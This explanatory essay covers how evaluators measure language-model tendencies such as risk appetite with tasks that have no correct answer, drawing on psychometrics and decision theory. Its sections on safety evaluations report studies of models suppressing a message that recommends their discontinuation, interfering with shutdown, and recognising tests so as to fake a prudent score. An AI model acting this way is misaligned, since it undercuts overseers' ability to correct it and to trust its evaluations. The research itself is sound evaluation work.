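# Measuring model propensities with tasks that have no correct answer

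## Propensities, capabilities and the basics of psychological measurement

In AI evaluation, a propensity is a model's systematic tendency to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise. Examples include taking risks, deferring to other people and expecting things to go well. Evaluators have mostly measured capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. They set problems with known answers and count the successes. Propensities are harder to measure because many of the decisions that reveal them have no known correct answer. Psychologists had the same problem with human character and developed tests that don't need an answer key. Researchers now apply such tests to language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

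Two language models might solve the same finance problems equally well but give different investment advice. If a 45-year-old client describes her savings, income and plans and asks how much to put into stocks, one model might recommend 40% and the other 65%. A competent human adviser could defend either figure, so the models' equal scores on the finance problems don't predict this difference. A score that did would have to measure a tendency that each model shows consistently across clients and wordings of the question.

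It would also have to exclude skill. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, notes that advisers must weigh a client's capacity for risk, meaning her resources and time horizon, as well as her willingness to take it. If a model recommends 65% because it overlooked that she needs the money in two years, the recommendation reflects a mistake rather than a taste for risk.

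The pair is imaginary, but real models do differ in this way. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had seven current models recommend a stock share for 100 American households. They described each household eleven times, changing only its stated willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. Each point raised the recommended share by an average of 5.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 7.8 for Mistral Large 4. Moving from 3 to 7 on the scale would therefore raise it by roughly 21 points for Claude and 31 for Mistral. The researchers did not compare the models' knowledge of finance, so skill may account for some of the gap.

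### Why more is not always better

More of a capability never lowers success. A model that gets better at arithmetic does not start failing sums it used to solve. With a propensity, however, both too much and too little can lower success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole approach on this difference. In one example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A model that avoids all risk takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, and both do worse than a model somewhere in between. A question's ideal band is the range of a propensity in which a model is likely to succeed on that question. For this question, the band runs from −3 to 1 on the paper's scale of risk aversion.

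Where the band lies depends on the situation. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one context and feed conflict in another. The foundation funds research and is asking for proposals on how to define and measure such tendencies.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) draws on philosophy to distinguish capabilities from propensities. It treats both as dispositions, which are properties that concern what would happen under certain conditions. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one increases the force and records when it breaks. Measuring a capability means increasing the difficulty of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, while measuring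 a propensity means increasing the incentive for the behavior of interest.

A second example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shows how this could work for a trivial preference. A model that likes red has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose the wrong pot, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking is. An evaluator could add money to the blue pot a dollar at a time until the model switched, to measure the strength of the preference in dollars.

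Ordinary performance also depends on both capability and propensity. A system that can find the most productive way to assign staff to tasks may still produce a poor plan because it favours one age group. We cannot tell from the poor plan alone whether capability or propensity was the cause, and separating them requires a formal model of how each affects success.

### How a language model comes to have tendencies

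Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Gamblers, actuaries, flatterers and contrarians all wrote parts of that collection, and the network learns to continue text by any of them. Post-training turns the network into an assistant, largely by reinforcing the kinds of answer that the developer wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Post-training can also produce propensities that nobody chose. For example, training that rewards caution about medicines may well make the assistant more cautious about investing too.

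The default assistant is the character a model shows when nobody gives it a persona, which is a character or role it is instructed to adopt. Personas are often assigned in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and they can change a model's answers a great deal. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave an investment firm's risk questionnaire to three models from 2024, 100 times each. When the prompt began by asking the model to suppose that it was an individual investor, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 24.7 points for risk tolerance, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 20.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 19.7. GPT-4o's average fell to 11.4 when the prompt specified a risk-averse individual and rose to 39.0 when it specified a risk-seeking one. Each change was more than twice the largest gap between the models. Even the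 baseline does not quite measure the default assistant, because the prompt had already given the model the role of an investor.

Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Early draws affect later ones, so two runs can end in different recommendations, and a propensity shows in the distribution of a model's answers rather than in any single answer. When Bakshi and colleagues sent the same client description twice, the recommended stock share moved by an average of 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.2 for Mistral Large 4. Changing the client's answer about risk moved it by 24 to 35 points, so the effect of chance was small by comparison. Chance would matter much more if an evaluator asked two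 models once each and their answers differed by only three points.

### Tools from psychology

A test's *construct* is the unobserved property it is meant to measure. Risk appetite, for example, is a construct that researchers infer from what a person or a model does. An *item* is one question or task in the test, such as a choice between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. Psychologists often treat the construct as a *latent trait*, a hidden quantity that each respondent has in some amount and that makes some answers more likely than others. If a model prefers the certain $10, the slow but safe delivery route and the proven supplier, a low level of one latent trait, risk appetite, could explain all three choices.

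In a *self-report* test, respondents describe themselves by answering questions such as "How willing are you to take risks in financial matters, from 0 to 10?" In an *indirect test*, the evaluator infers a trait from how respondents perform a task instead of asking them about the trait. To measure risk-taking, for example, an evaluator could have a model plan fifty deliveries, each by either a short road that sometimes floods or a long one that never does, and count how often it chooses the short road.

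A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when the scores rise together exactly along a line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If ten models each score five points higher on a second test than on the first, the correlation between the tests is still 1.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree. People's answers about risk can have low reliability. A large American survey asked the same people the same question about risk, with four levels of answer, in 2007 and 2009. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 3,712 of these households and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two years, with 41% of households changing their answer. The financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some of those changes reflected real shifts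 in attitude. But the correlation was still only 0.54 in a Berlin study with a six-month gap and no crisis.

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of such errors, treats an observed answer *x* as the sum of a true level *t* and random noise *e*:

x = t + e

Reliability is then the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences, var(t)/var(x), and the correlation between answers on two occasions estimates it. A reliability of 0.47 means that a little under half of the variation reflects lasting differences between people, so an extreme answer probably overstates how far someone is from the average. In the American survey, the average answer in 2007 was 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 4. If we know only that a household chose 3, the best estimate of its true level is 1.72 + 0.47 × (3 − 1.72), or about 2.3.

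Language models can answer repeated questions much more consistently than people do, but this consistency can be misleading. In the questionnaire study by Cho and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave almost the same answers in all 100 runs. One item asks which investments the respondent owns or has owned. Gemini has never owned any, so its consistent answer describes an invented investor. More repetitions would not make that answer evidence of how the model handles risk.

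The property missing there is *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Psychologists have competing theories of what validity requires, but the basic problem is that different tendencies can produce the same score. In the delivery test, a model that favours the short road may simply value speed highly. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. Suppose one model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than others do. It may have a weaker tendency towards self-preservation, or a weaker tendency to meddle with any process humans have set up. Both explanations fit the count equally well, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown.

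### Who wants propensities measured

The European Union has written the demand into policy. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models. The English text of that part, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, uses "model propensities" to cover "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". It treats propensities as possible sources of large-scale risk and gives ten examples, including discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. The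 list, which is not meant to be complete, does not include risk appetite, optimism or deference.

Before releasing a model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the model's propensities and capabilities. They must use capabilities to define the risk levels that determine whether a release is acceptable, and they "may additionally incorporate" propensities. A company can therefore report its model's propensities but leave them out of its risk levels. The glossary defines internal validity (sound results within the test setting) and external validity (results that carry over to behaviour outside it), but not construct validity.

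*PropensityBench*, a set of tests for what a model would do if it had dangerous capabilities, argues that propensities matter for safety because a model may hide a capability or acquire one quickly. A finding that a model cannot do harm today is therefore only limited reassurance, and it is also important to know what the model would tend to do if it could.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for such tendencies by changing a model's circumstances. In one of the 11 simulated settings that Järviniemi and colleagues built at AISI, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers record whether the model suppresses that message. Across the settings, they varied 12 factors independently, such as whether humans would review the assistant's actions, and collected over 600,000 samples from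 23 models. According to *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary for general readers, a conflict between the assistant's goals and the humans' goals raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. The first versions of the tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and the team had to rework them until some appeared. The rates are therefore little evidence of how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, and the comparison between conditions is more informative.

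Anthropic measures a wider range of behaviour. For its September 2026 models, another AI model ran about 4,100 investigations of each model studied, based on about 2,100 scenarios. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, warmth and reckless tool use, which is close to risk appetite. Another dimension, behaviour consistency, measures how similarly a model acts when the same or a similar scenario is repeated, so it resembles a reliability check. Anthropic cautions that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

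In most of this work, evaluators can say which behaviour is bad, such as suppressing the message. They can't do this when scoring risk appetite, optimism or deference, because a response such as recommending 65% in stocks may be sensible. The value of such a score depends on whether it measures the disposition rather than skill or a habit of choosing the first option on the list. It also depends on whether a model can fake the score, for instance by recognising a test and answering as a prudent assistant should, and whether the score holds when the same model takes on another role.

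## What it means for a task to have no correct answer

Evaluators who say that a question has no correct answer can mean that the answer depends on taste, that it exists but is unknown, that informed people dispute it, or that it is correct only relative to a goal. Two models that answer differently may therefore differ in taste, knowledge, values or the goal they assume, and not all of these are propensities.

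### Four kinds of question

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) asked language models, "How likely would you be to take a skydiving class, from 1 to 7?" and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. xAI's Grok 4.20 chose 6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra chose 3. Neither model made a mistake, because the question is about taste and no further fact about skydiving could make either answer wrong.

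The question "Will the new bridge open on its planned date in 2028?" has a correct answer that nobody knows yet. If one model gives a probability of 80% and another gives 40%, the higher figure may come from optimism or from better knowledge of bridge building. An evaluator can find out which by collecting many such forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. If about 80% of the bridges open on time, the model that gave 80% was well informed.

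Waiting will not reveal a correct answer to a question such as "How much should a government pay today to prevent $1 billion of flood damage in 100 years?" The answer depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit is marked down for each year of delay. At 1% a year the government should pay up to about $370 million, and at 5% only about $7.6 million. Economists with the same evidence disagree about the rate, partly because they disagree about what people today owe to later generations. A model's answer may reflect a value of its own or the side that wrote more of its training data.

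Finally, suppose a manager has twelve jobs to hand out and pays by the job. Ana needs one hour for each and Ben needs two. If the goal is to use as little working time as possible, Ana should do all twelve, which takes 12 hours. If the goal is equal pay, each should do six, which takes 18 hours in total. The question of how to divide the jobs has a correct answer only once someone states the goal. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such conflicts, including one between efficiency and equality. It lets the model choose the balance and records that choice. It also includes the same or a very similar task with a single stated goal, which is an ordinary capability test with an answer key.

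### A certain $10 or a chance of more

The earlier choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 is harder to classify. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues judge risky choices by expected value, which is the sum of an option's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. They therefore treat the 50% chance of $30 as the correct answer, because its expected value of $15 is the highest of the three.

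Expected value is a good guide when the same choice comes up many times. Over 100 rounds, the $30 gamble pays $1,500 on average and the certain option pays $1,000. The gambler has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of ending up with less than $1,000. But someone who faces the choice once has an even chance of getting nothing.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows for this. It replaces each payoff *x* with its utility *u*(*x*), a number for how much the outcome is worth to the agent, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility:

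EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The theory requires an agent's choices to fit together but leaves the shape of *u* to the agent. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the agent is risk-averse. The square root has this property, and an agent with that utility function takes the $10:

| Utility of winning $x | $10 for certain | 50% chance of $30 | 1% chance of $500 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
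| x | 10 | 15 | 5 | $30 gamble |
| √x | 3.16 | 2.74 | 0.22 | Certain $10 |
| x² | 100 | 450 | 2,500 | $500 gamble |

Each of the three options is best for some utility function, so the theory alone rules out none of them.

### Rabin's calibration argument

The table applies utility to the money won in this one choice. Economists more often apply it to a person's total wealth, because a dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. This changes the result a great deal. Suppose an agent has W dollars before the choice and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, a common assumption. It prefers the certain $10 to the $30 gamble only if (W + 10)² > W(W + 30), which simplifies to W < 10.

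The economist Matthew Rabin showed that the problem does not depend on the logarithm. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), he argues that any such utility function that produces noticeable caution about small sums also produces absurd caution about large ones. His reasoning applies to the $10 and the $30. Someone who already had the $10 would see the gamble as a coin toss that loses $10 or gains $20. Suppose an agent refuses this toss at every level of wealth, and each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the last. Let *a* be the utility it would lose by losing $10.

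1. Since the agent refuses the toss, gaining $20 adds at most *a*.
2. The second half of that $20 is worth at most *a*/2. The agent would also refuse the toss if it were $20 richer, so the next $20 adds at most *a*/2, the $20 after that at most *a*/4, and so on. Even an unlimited prize therefore adds no more than 2*a*.
3. Losing $20 costs more than 2*a*. The first $10 lost costs *a*. The agent would also refuse the toss if it were $10 poorer, so losing another $10 from there costs at least as much as gaining $20 from there is worth. That $20 contains the first $10, worth *a*, and $10 more.

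The agent therefore refuses any coin toss it could lose $20 on, however large the prize. It would choose a certain $20 over a 50% chance of a billion dollars, which hardly anyone would do.

Rabin's argument also applies to people who refuse a bet only below a certain level of wealth. For example, if a person refuses even odds of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must also refuse even odds of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

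Rabin concludes that people's caution about small sums must have another source, and he suggests loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses from the status quo more strongly than gains. This could explain taking the $10 if the agent already thinks of the $10 as its own. According to *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006), Cox and Sadiraj reply instead that the problem affects utility of wealth but not utility of income. The square-root agent in the table illustrates this, since it takes $10 over a 50% chance of $30 but accepts the gamble once the prize exceeds $40. However, because it judges each choice in isolation, it gives up $500 on average over 100 choices between $10 and the $30 gamble. Dropping expected utility may not avoid the problem either, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments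 apply to other theories of choice.

The item therefore has a correct answer only relative to a goal. If the instructions are to make as much money as possible on average, the $30 gamble is correct and an evaluator can mark the other two options wrong. Without a stated goal, taking the $10 is not an error. It is hard to defend as a fixed policy for an agent that cares only about its total wealth, because it conflicts with other choices the agent would make, but an evaluator cannot see that conflict in a single answer. A test that marks the $10 as a failure measures how far a model departs from maximising expected value, which is reasonable to measure as long as nobody reads the failures as mistakes.

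### Scoring without an answer key

The simplest method is to count how often a model chooses the option that reflects a given propensity. If a model takes the safer option in 28 of 40 choices, it scores 70% for caution. The score depends heavily on the items. The same model might score 40% if the evaluator doubled every gamble's prize. Counts are therefore useful for comparing models on identical items, but are hard to interpret on their own. The evaluator also needs a rule for replies in which the model declines to choose.

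A more informative method is to change one feature of an item and see how the answer changes. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow this method from stated-preference economics, which uses surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality programme, and varied the yearly tax from $20 to $3,000. They defined a model's valuation as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. Nobody knows the right valuation, but support should fall as the tax rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's yes votes fell to zero at $3,000 and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell to 8%. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that tax, and Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its trials across the full range of taxes.

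Such comparisons test whether answers are coherent, which is a weaker standard than correctness. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score, yet Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. A model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, without considering the programme. Tests of optimism use the same method when they pair questions about the probabilities of good and bad events.

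Human answers can also provide a scale for interpreting models' scores. Fish, Sosa and Murthy gave a 30-question survey about risky activities to 547 adults in the United States and Britain. The average score was 3.03 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.72, which is roughly how far a typical person was from the average. Grok 4.20 scored 3.34, or (3.34 − 3.03)/0.72 = 0.43 standard deviations above the human average. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.06, or 1.35 standard deviations below it. The human average is only a reference point, because it would change with a different sample of people and a model can reason well and still score far from it.

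None of these methods suits long written advice, which has no options to count. Evaluators can instead show a judge two responses to the same request and ask which is riskier. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such verdicts into one score for each respondent. It assumes that the probability of the judge calling A's response riskier than B's depends only on the difference between their scores, *s*:

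P(A riskier than B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose a judge finds A riskier than B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B riskier than C in 60 of 100. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so A's score is ln 4 = 1.39 above B's, and B's is ln 1.5 = 0.41 above C's. Only differences matter, so evaluators can set the average to zero, which gives A 1.06, B −0.33 and C −0.73. The model then predicts odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 that the judge will find A riskier than C, or 86% of comparisons. If the judge found A riskier than C only half the time, no set of scores would fit all the verdicts, and "riskier" might not be a single scale.

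Fish, Sosa and Murthy used this method on models' advice about 508 real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career. GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 for riskiness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.74. With a gap of 1.39, a judge that has to pick the riskier advice should pick GPT-4.1's about 80% of the time. A score of zero means average among the models compared, so if those models are cautious overall, a model that scores zero is cautious too.

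The scores also depend on the judge, which in this study was another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rankings barely changed when the researchers used two other models as judges, with correlations of at least 0.96. But the judge gave exactly the same verdict as the person who had written the dilemma in only 66% of cases, compared with 39% expected by chance. The judge models may therefore agree with one another but share a view of risk that differs from people's. Writing style could also sway them, since blunt advice can sound riskier than the same advice put gently. To check for this, the researchers reduced each response to the action it recommended, such as quitting a job or keeping it, and scored the models again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the original.

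### Control items

A test with no answer key still needs some items that can be answered wrongly. The most useful of these contain a *dominated* option, one that is worse than another option whatever the respondent's tastes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues include a choice between a guaranteed $500 in funding, a guaranteed $400 and a 75.2% chance of $515. A cautious researcher and a reckless one might choose differently between the guaranteed $500 and the gamble, but neither has a reason to prefer $400 to $500. A model that picks the $400 has misread the question or answered at random.

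The 1% chance of $500 in the earlier item does not work as a control because, as the table shows, a sufficiently risk-seeking agent would choose it. Adding the option "$8 for certain" to that item would provide a control.

Dominated options also allow a rough correction for guessing. For example, on a test of three-option items, a model might pick the safe option 60% of the time, the risky one 36% and the dominated one 4%. If it picks the dominated option only when guessing, and its guesses are spread evenly, then about 12% of its answers are guesses, 4 percentage points for each option. Removing them leaves 56 points for the safe option and 32 for the risky one, so the model picks the safe option about 64% of the time when it isn't guessing. The correction fails if the model tends to choose a particular position in the list, because its guesses then won't be spread evenly.

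The same principle applies across items. Alexander and Kling asked models to value a programme covering the household's local watershed, the area that drains into its river, and another covering a region about 25 times larger that contained it. The larger programme should be worth at least as much, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued it below the local one in five of eight comparisons. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 put the local programme at $1,620 a year and the regional one at $919. A person who answered this way might just have an odd preference, but the models were acting as advisers, and an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made an error.

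A model can also pass a control just by giving the same answer every time. If it votes yes at every price, as Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always did, its answers will never place a lower value on the larger programme than on the smaller one within the range of prices tested. The evaluator should therefore check that answers change with price before counting a pass on any other control.

### Skills that still affect the score

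A task with no correct answer still takes skill, because the respondent has to read the item correctly, and long scenarios contain more details to overlook. If a model misses that the regional programme includes the household's own river, its low valuation does not reflect how much it values clean water.

Many items also require arithmetic. In a choice between $400 for certain and a 75.2% chance of $515, the gamble's expected value is about $387. A model that chooses by expected value but miscalculates the gamble's as $420 will take the gamble and be counted as risk-seeking. Fish, Sosa and Murthy therefore required models to score at least 95% on questions about risky choices that do have correct answers, and to behave consistently across repeated and related questions. Only 29 of their 54 models met both conditions.

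Stronger models may be better at recognising the expected reply, which causes the opposite problem. The models' training data almost certainly includes standard psychological surveys and articles explaining how to score them. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of their water-quality scale to make recall less likely, but they acknowledge that a model may still recognise what such tests measure. Fish, Sosa and Murthy found that models often treated gambles with a $10 prize as maths problems and gave the answer that maximises expected value, even when their choices differed clearly at higher stakes. The $10, $30 and $500 item closely resembles those problems. A model that takes the $30 gamble may be reproducing the textbook answer, and might still be cautious with someone's savings.

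## Indirect tests of human traits and their use on language models

Psychologists usually rely on self-reports, which are cheap and often useful but depend on respondents knowing themselves and answering honestly. A job applicant who reads "I lose my temper easily" can guess which answer the employer wants, and a man who starts most of his arguments may believe that other people start them. Forced-choice questionnaires, which make respondents choose between equally flattering statements, address dishonesty but not poor self-knowledge. Indirect tests address both by giving people a task other than describing themselves. Psychologists then have to justify inferring the trait from behavior on the task, and that inference has often turned out to be weak.

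### Giving people a chance to misbehave

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of about 11,000 American schoolchildren by giving them opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one procedure from their *Studies in Deceit* (1928), pupils took an ordinary school test, and the researchers collected the papers and secretly recorded the answers. They later returned the papers with an answer key, asked the pupils to mark their own work, and counted any change from a wrong answer to a right one as cheating.

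Children who cheated on one kind of test were only slightly more likely to cheat on another. The average correlation between two different tests was about 0.23, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends mainly on the situation. Later psychologists replied that a single test is a poor measure of a trait but that a total over many tests can be a good one. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their total:

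reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine tests with an average correlation of 0.23, this comes to 2.07/2.84, or 0.73. A child's total over nine tests would therefore predict the total over nine similar ones fairly well, even though the score on one test predicts the score on another poorly. The marking procedure also partly measured schoolwork, because a pupil who had every answer right had nothing to change.

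The psychologist Raymond Cattell extended the idea to personality in general. In his objective tests, respondents know that they are taking a test but not which part of their behaviour is scored. One, the "fidgetometer", was a chair that recorded how much a person moved. Fidgeting could reflect anxiety or boredom, so Cattell did not rely on any one measure. He gave people many tests, used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of scores that rise and fall together, and treated each group as evidence of a trait. Individual tests were often unreliable, and in 1973 Skinner and Howarth found that the factors from objective tests were largely independent of those from questionnaires. The correlations do not show whether the two methods measure different parts of personality or at least one of them measures personality poorly.

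### Stories about ambiguous pictures

Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan introduced the Thematic Apperception Test in the 1930s. The psychologist shows a series of pictures of ambiguous situations, such as a figure huddled on the floor with a gun nearby. For each one, the respondent tells a story about what is happening, what led up to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. In theory, people fill in what the picture leaves open with their own motives and conflicts. Someone who often tells stories about characters striving to succeed would score high on the need for achievement.

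Murray and Morgan's test had no standard scoring system, so different psychologists scored stories differently. Trained raters who use a detailed manual can agree well, but the scores often vary from one story to another by the same respondent. In a 1972 review, Doris Entwisle found that internal consistency, the reliability estimated from agreement among a test's parts, rarely exceeded 0.4 for achievement scores. Defenders reply that people avoid telling the same story twice, which lowers consistency without making the total score meaningless. The test has some predictive power. When William Spangler pooled studies of achievement motivation in 1992, the story scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with outcomes such as grades and income, compared with 0.15 for questionnaires.

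### Reaction times

The Implicit Association Test uses the speed at which people sort words to measure how strongly they associate two ideas. *An Open-Source Web App for Creating and Scoring Qualtrics-based Implicit Association Test* (2021) illustrates the procedure with flowers and insects. In one part, respondents press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. In the other part, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Most people are slower in this part, which suggests that they associate flowers with pleasant things.

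The usual score, *D*, is the difference between the average reaction times divided by the standard deviation of all the reaction times. If someone takes 700 milliseconds on average with the easier pairing and 850 with the harder one, and the standard deviation is 300, then *D* is 150/300 = 0.5. Researchers remove answers that are too fast or too slow to be informative. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of attitudes to a Dutch street language, removed answers faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than 10 seconds.

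The test became famous as a measure of racial bias that people hid or did not know they had. Its reliability is moderate, with a correlation of about 0.5 between two sittings according to a 2020 review by Greenwald and Lai. Its predictive power is disputed. A meta-analysis of 122 studies, summarised in *Detection of Racial Bias from Physiological Responses* (2021), found that the test predicted behaviour better than self-reports did on sensitive topics such as race. *Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)* (2023) attributes 99% of the differences between racial groups to factors other than implicit bias, and argues that the test probably measures mostly general reaction speed. Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to reduce the influence of reaction speed, but what remains is not necessarily prejudice, because a person may associate a group with bad things either because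 they dislike it or because they know that other people do.

### Conditional reasoning

The organisational psychologist Lawrence James designed a personality test that looks like a logic exam. James argued that aggressive people, like everyone else, want to see themselves as reasonable, so they develop "justification mechanisms", ways of thinking that make aggression seem justified. He thought these mechanisms also affect which conclusions seem logical to them in problems unrelated to their own lives. A psychologist can therefore look for an aggressive motive by giving people reasoning problems with two defensible answers and seeing which one they prefer.

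Park and Lee (2019), in *Revisiting the Faking Issues of the CRT-A with Koreans*, reproduce a sample item. It describes the principle of "an eye for an eye", under which anyone who suffers an injury should inflict the same injury in return, and asks for the biggest problem with this plan. The options are, in slightly shortened form:

- It tells people to "turn the other cheek".
- It offers no friendly way to settle a conflict.
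- It works only at certain times of the year.
- People have to wait for an attack before they can strike.

The first option contradicts the principle, and the third is irrelevant to it. The second and fourth both point to real drawbacks, but someone who picks the fourth objects only that retaliation has to wait. James took this as a sign of retribution bias, the assumption that getting even matters more than preserving a relationship. He described five other biases, including tendencies to assume that people mean harm and to treat dealings with others as contests for dominance.

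The Conditional Reasoning Test for Aggression has 22 such items and three ordinary reasoning problems that help disguise its purpose. Each aggressive answer scores one point. The illogical options work like the dominated options described earlier, and researchers exclude people who often choose them. James and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.82 between alternate forms, so the scores are fairly reliable.

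In *A conditional reasoning measure for aggression* (2005), James and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.44 between test scores and aggressive behaviour across 11 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* (2010) covered more than twice as many people and found a correlation of only 0.16 with harmful behaviour at work. The correlation was 0.10 for the version of the test on sale at the time.

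Suppose that half of a firm's employees misbehave and that the test labels half of all employees aggressive. With a correlation of 0.44, 72% of the labelled employees would misbehave, compared with 28% of the others. With 0.16, the figures would be 58% and 42%, and with 0.10 they would be 55% and 45%. At a correlation of 0.10, an employer who rejected applicants labelled aggressive would turn away 45 good employees for every 55 bad ones.

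When the meta-analysis left out studies that recorded only whether a rare kind of misconduct had occurred, the estimates rose to between 0.24 and 0.26, still far below James's figure. The two teams classified some studies differently, but the results were nearly the same under James's classification, so this does not explain the gap.

### What happens when people learn the purpose

The conditional reasoning test is supposed to resist faking because people think they are solving logic problems. In *Measurement issues associated with conditional reasoning tests* (2007), LeBreton and colleagues found that people could not fake it when they did not know what it measured. Job applicants, who have a reason to look good, had about the same average scores as students and existing employees. Telling people the test's purpose changed their scores, but not always in the expected direction. One group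 was told that the test detects aggression but was still asked to choose the most logical answers. This group chose more aggressive answers than the control group. LeBreton and colleagues suggested that some participants had understood aggression as assertiveness.

Park and Lee tested this explanation by leaving out the word. They divided 488 Korean students into three groups. Students with the normal instructions chose 6.08 aggressive answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.15. A second group, told only that the test measured personality and asked for the most logical answers, chose 5.56. Knowing that the test measured personality therefore had a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The third group was told that the test measured aggression and asked to pick the aggressive answers. It chose 14.02 on average, so students could find most of the aggressive answers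 when they looked for them.

*IT'S A TRAP! Faking and faking detection on conditional reasoning tests* (Schoen, Williams and colleagues, 2022) studied whether more than 600 participants could fake their results on a test of aggression. They could easily make themselves look more aggressive, but knowing what the test measured was not enough to look less aggressive. They also needed some training in how the items work. One likely reason for the difference is that most people already score low, which leaves little room for improvement.

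The same researchers developed items to detect people who try to look good. Each item has one answer that sounds aggressive but is clearly the most logical, and another that sounds kind but is implausible. Someone who treats the item as a logic problem picks the first, while someone trying to seem peaceful picks the second. Schoen and colleagues found that these items detected attempts to look good even when the attempts had failed.

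Some tests of this type may not resist faking. Fine and Gottleib-Litvin (2013) built a conditional reasoning test of integrity that predicted behaviour when people answered honestly but not when they faked. The format offers some protection, but each new test needs its own evidence that it resists faking.

### Judging situations

A situational judgement test describes a situation and asks which course of action to take. For example, the situation might be that a colleague presents your analysis as his own in a meeting, and you can correct him on the spot, speak to him afterwards, tell your manager or let it go. Psychologists score the answers by comparing them with experts' opinions or by how strongly each action expresses a trait such as assertiveness. The second method relies on the idea, which Motowidlo, Hooper and Jackson set out in 2006, that people see actions as more effective when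 they fit their own character.

These tests predict job performance moderately well. A 2007 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 after correcting for errors in the performance ratings. The tests' internal consistency is often low, partly because a single situation can involve several traits. For example, telling the manager about the stolen analysis may reflect assertiveness, respect for authority or a grudge. A test that asks "What should you do?" is closer to a test of knowledge, while one that asks "What would you do?" is closer to a self-report.

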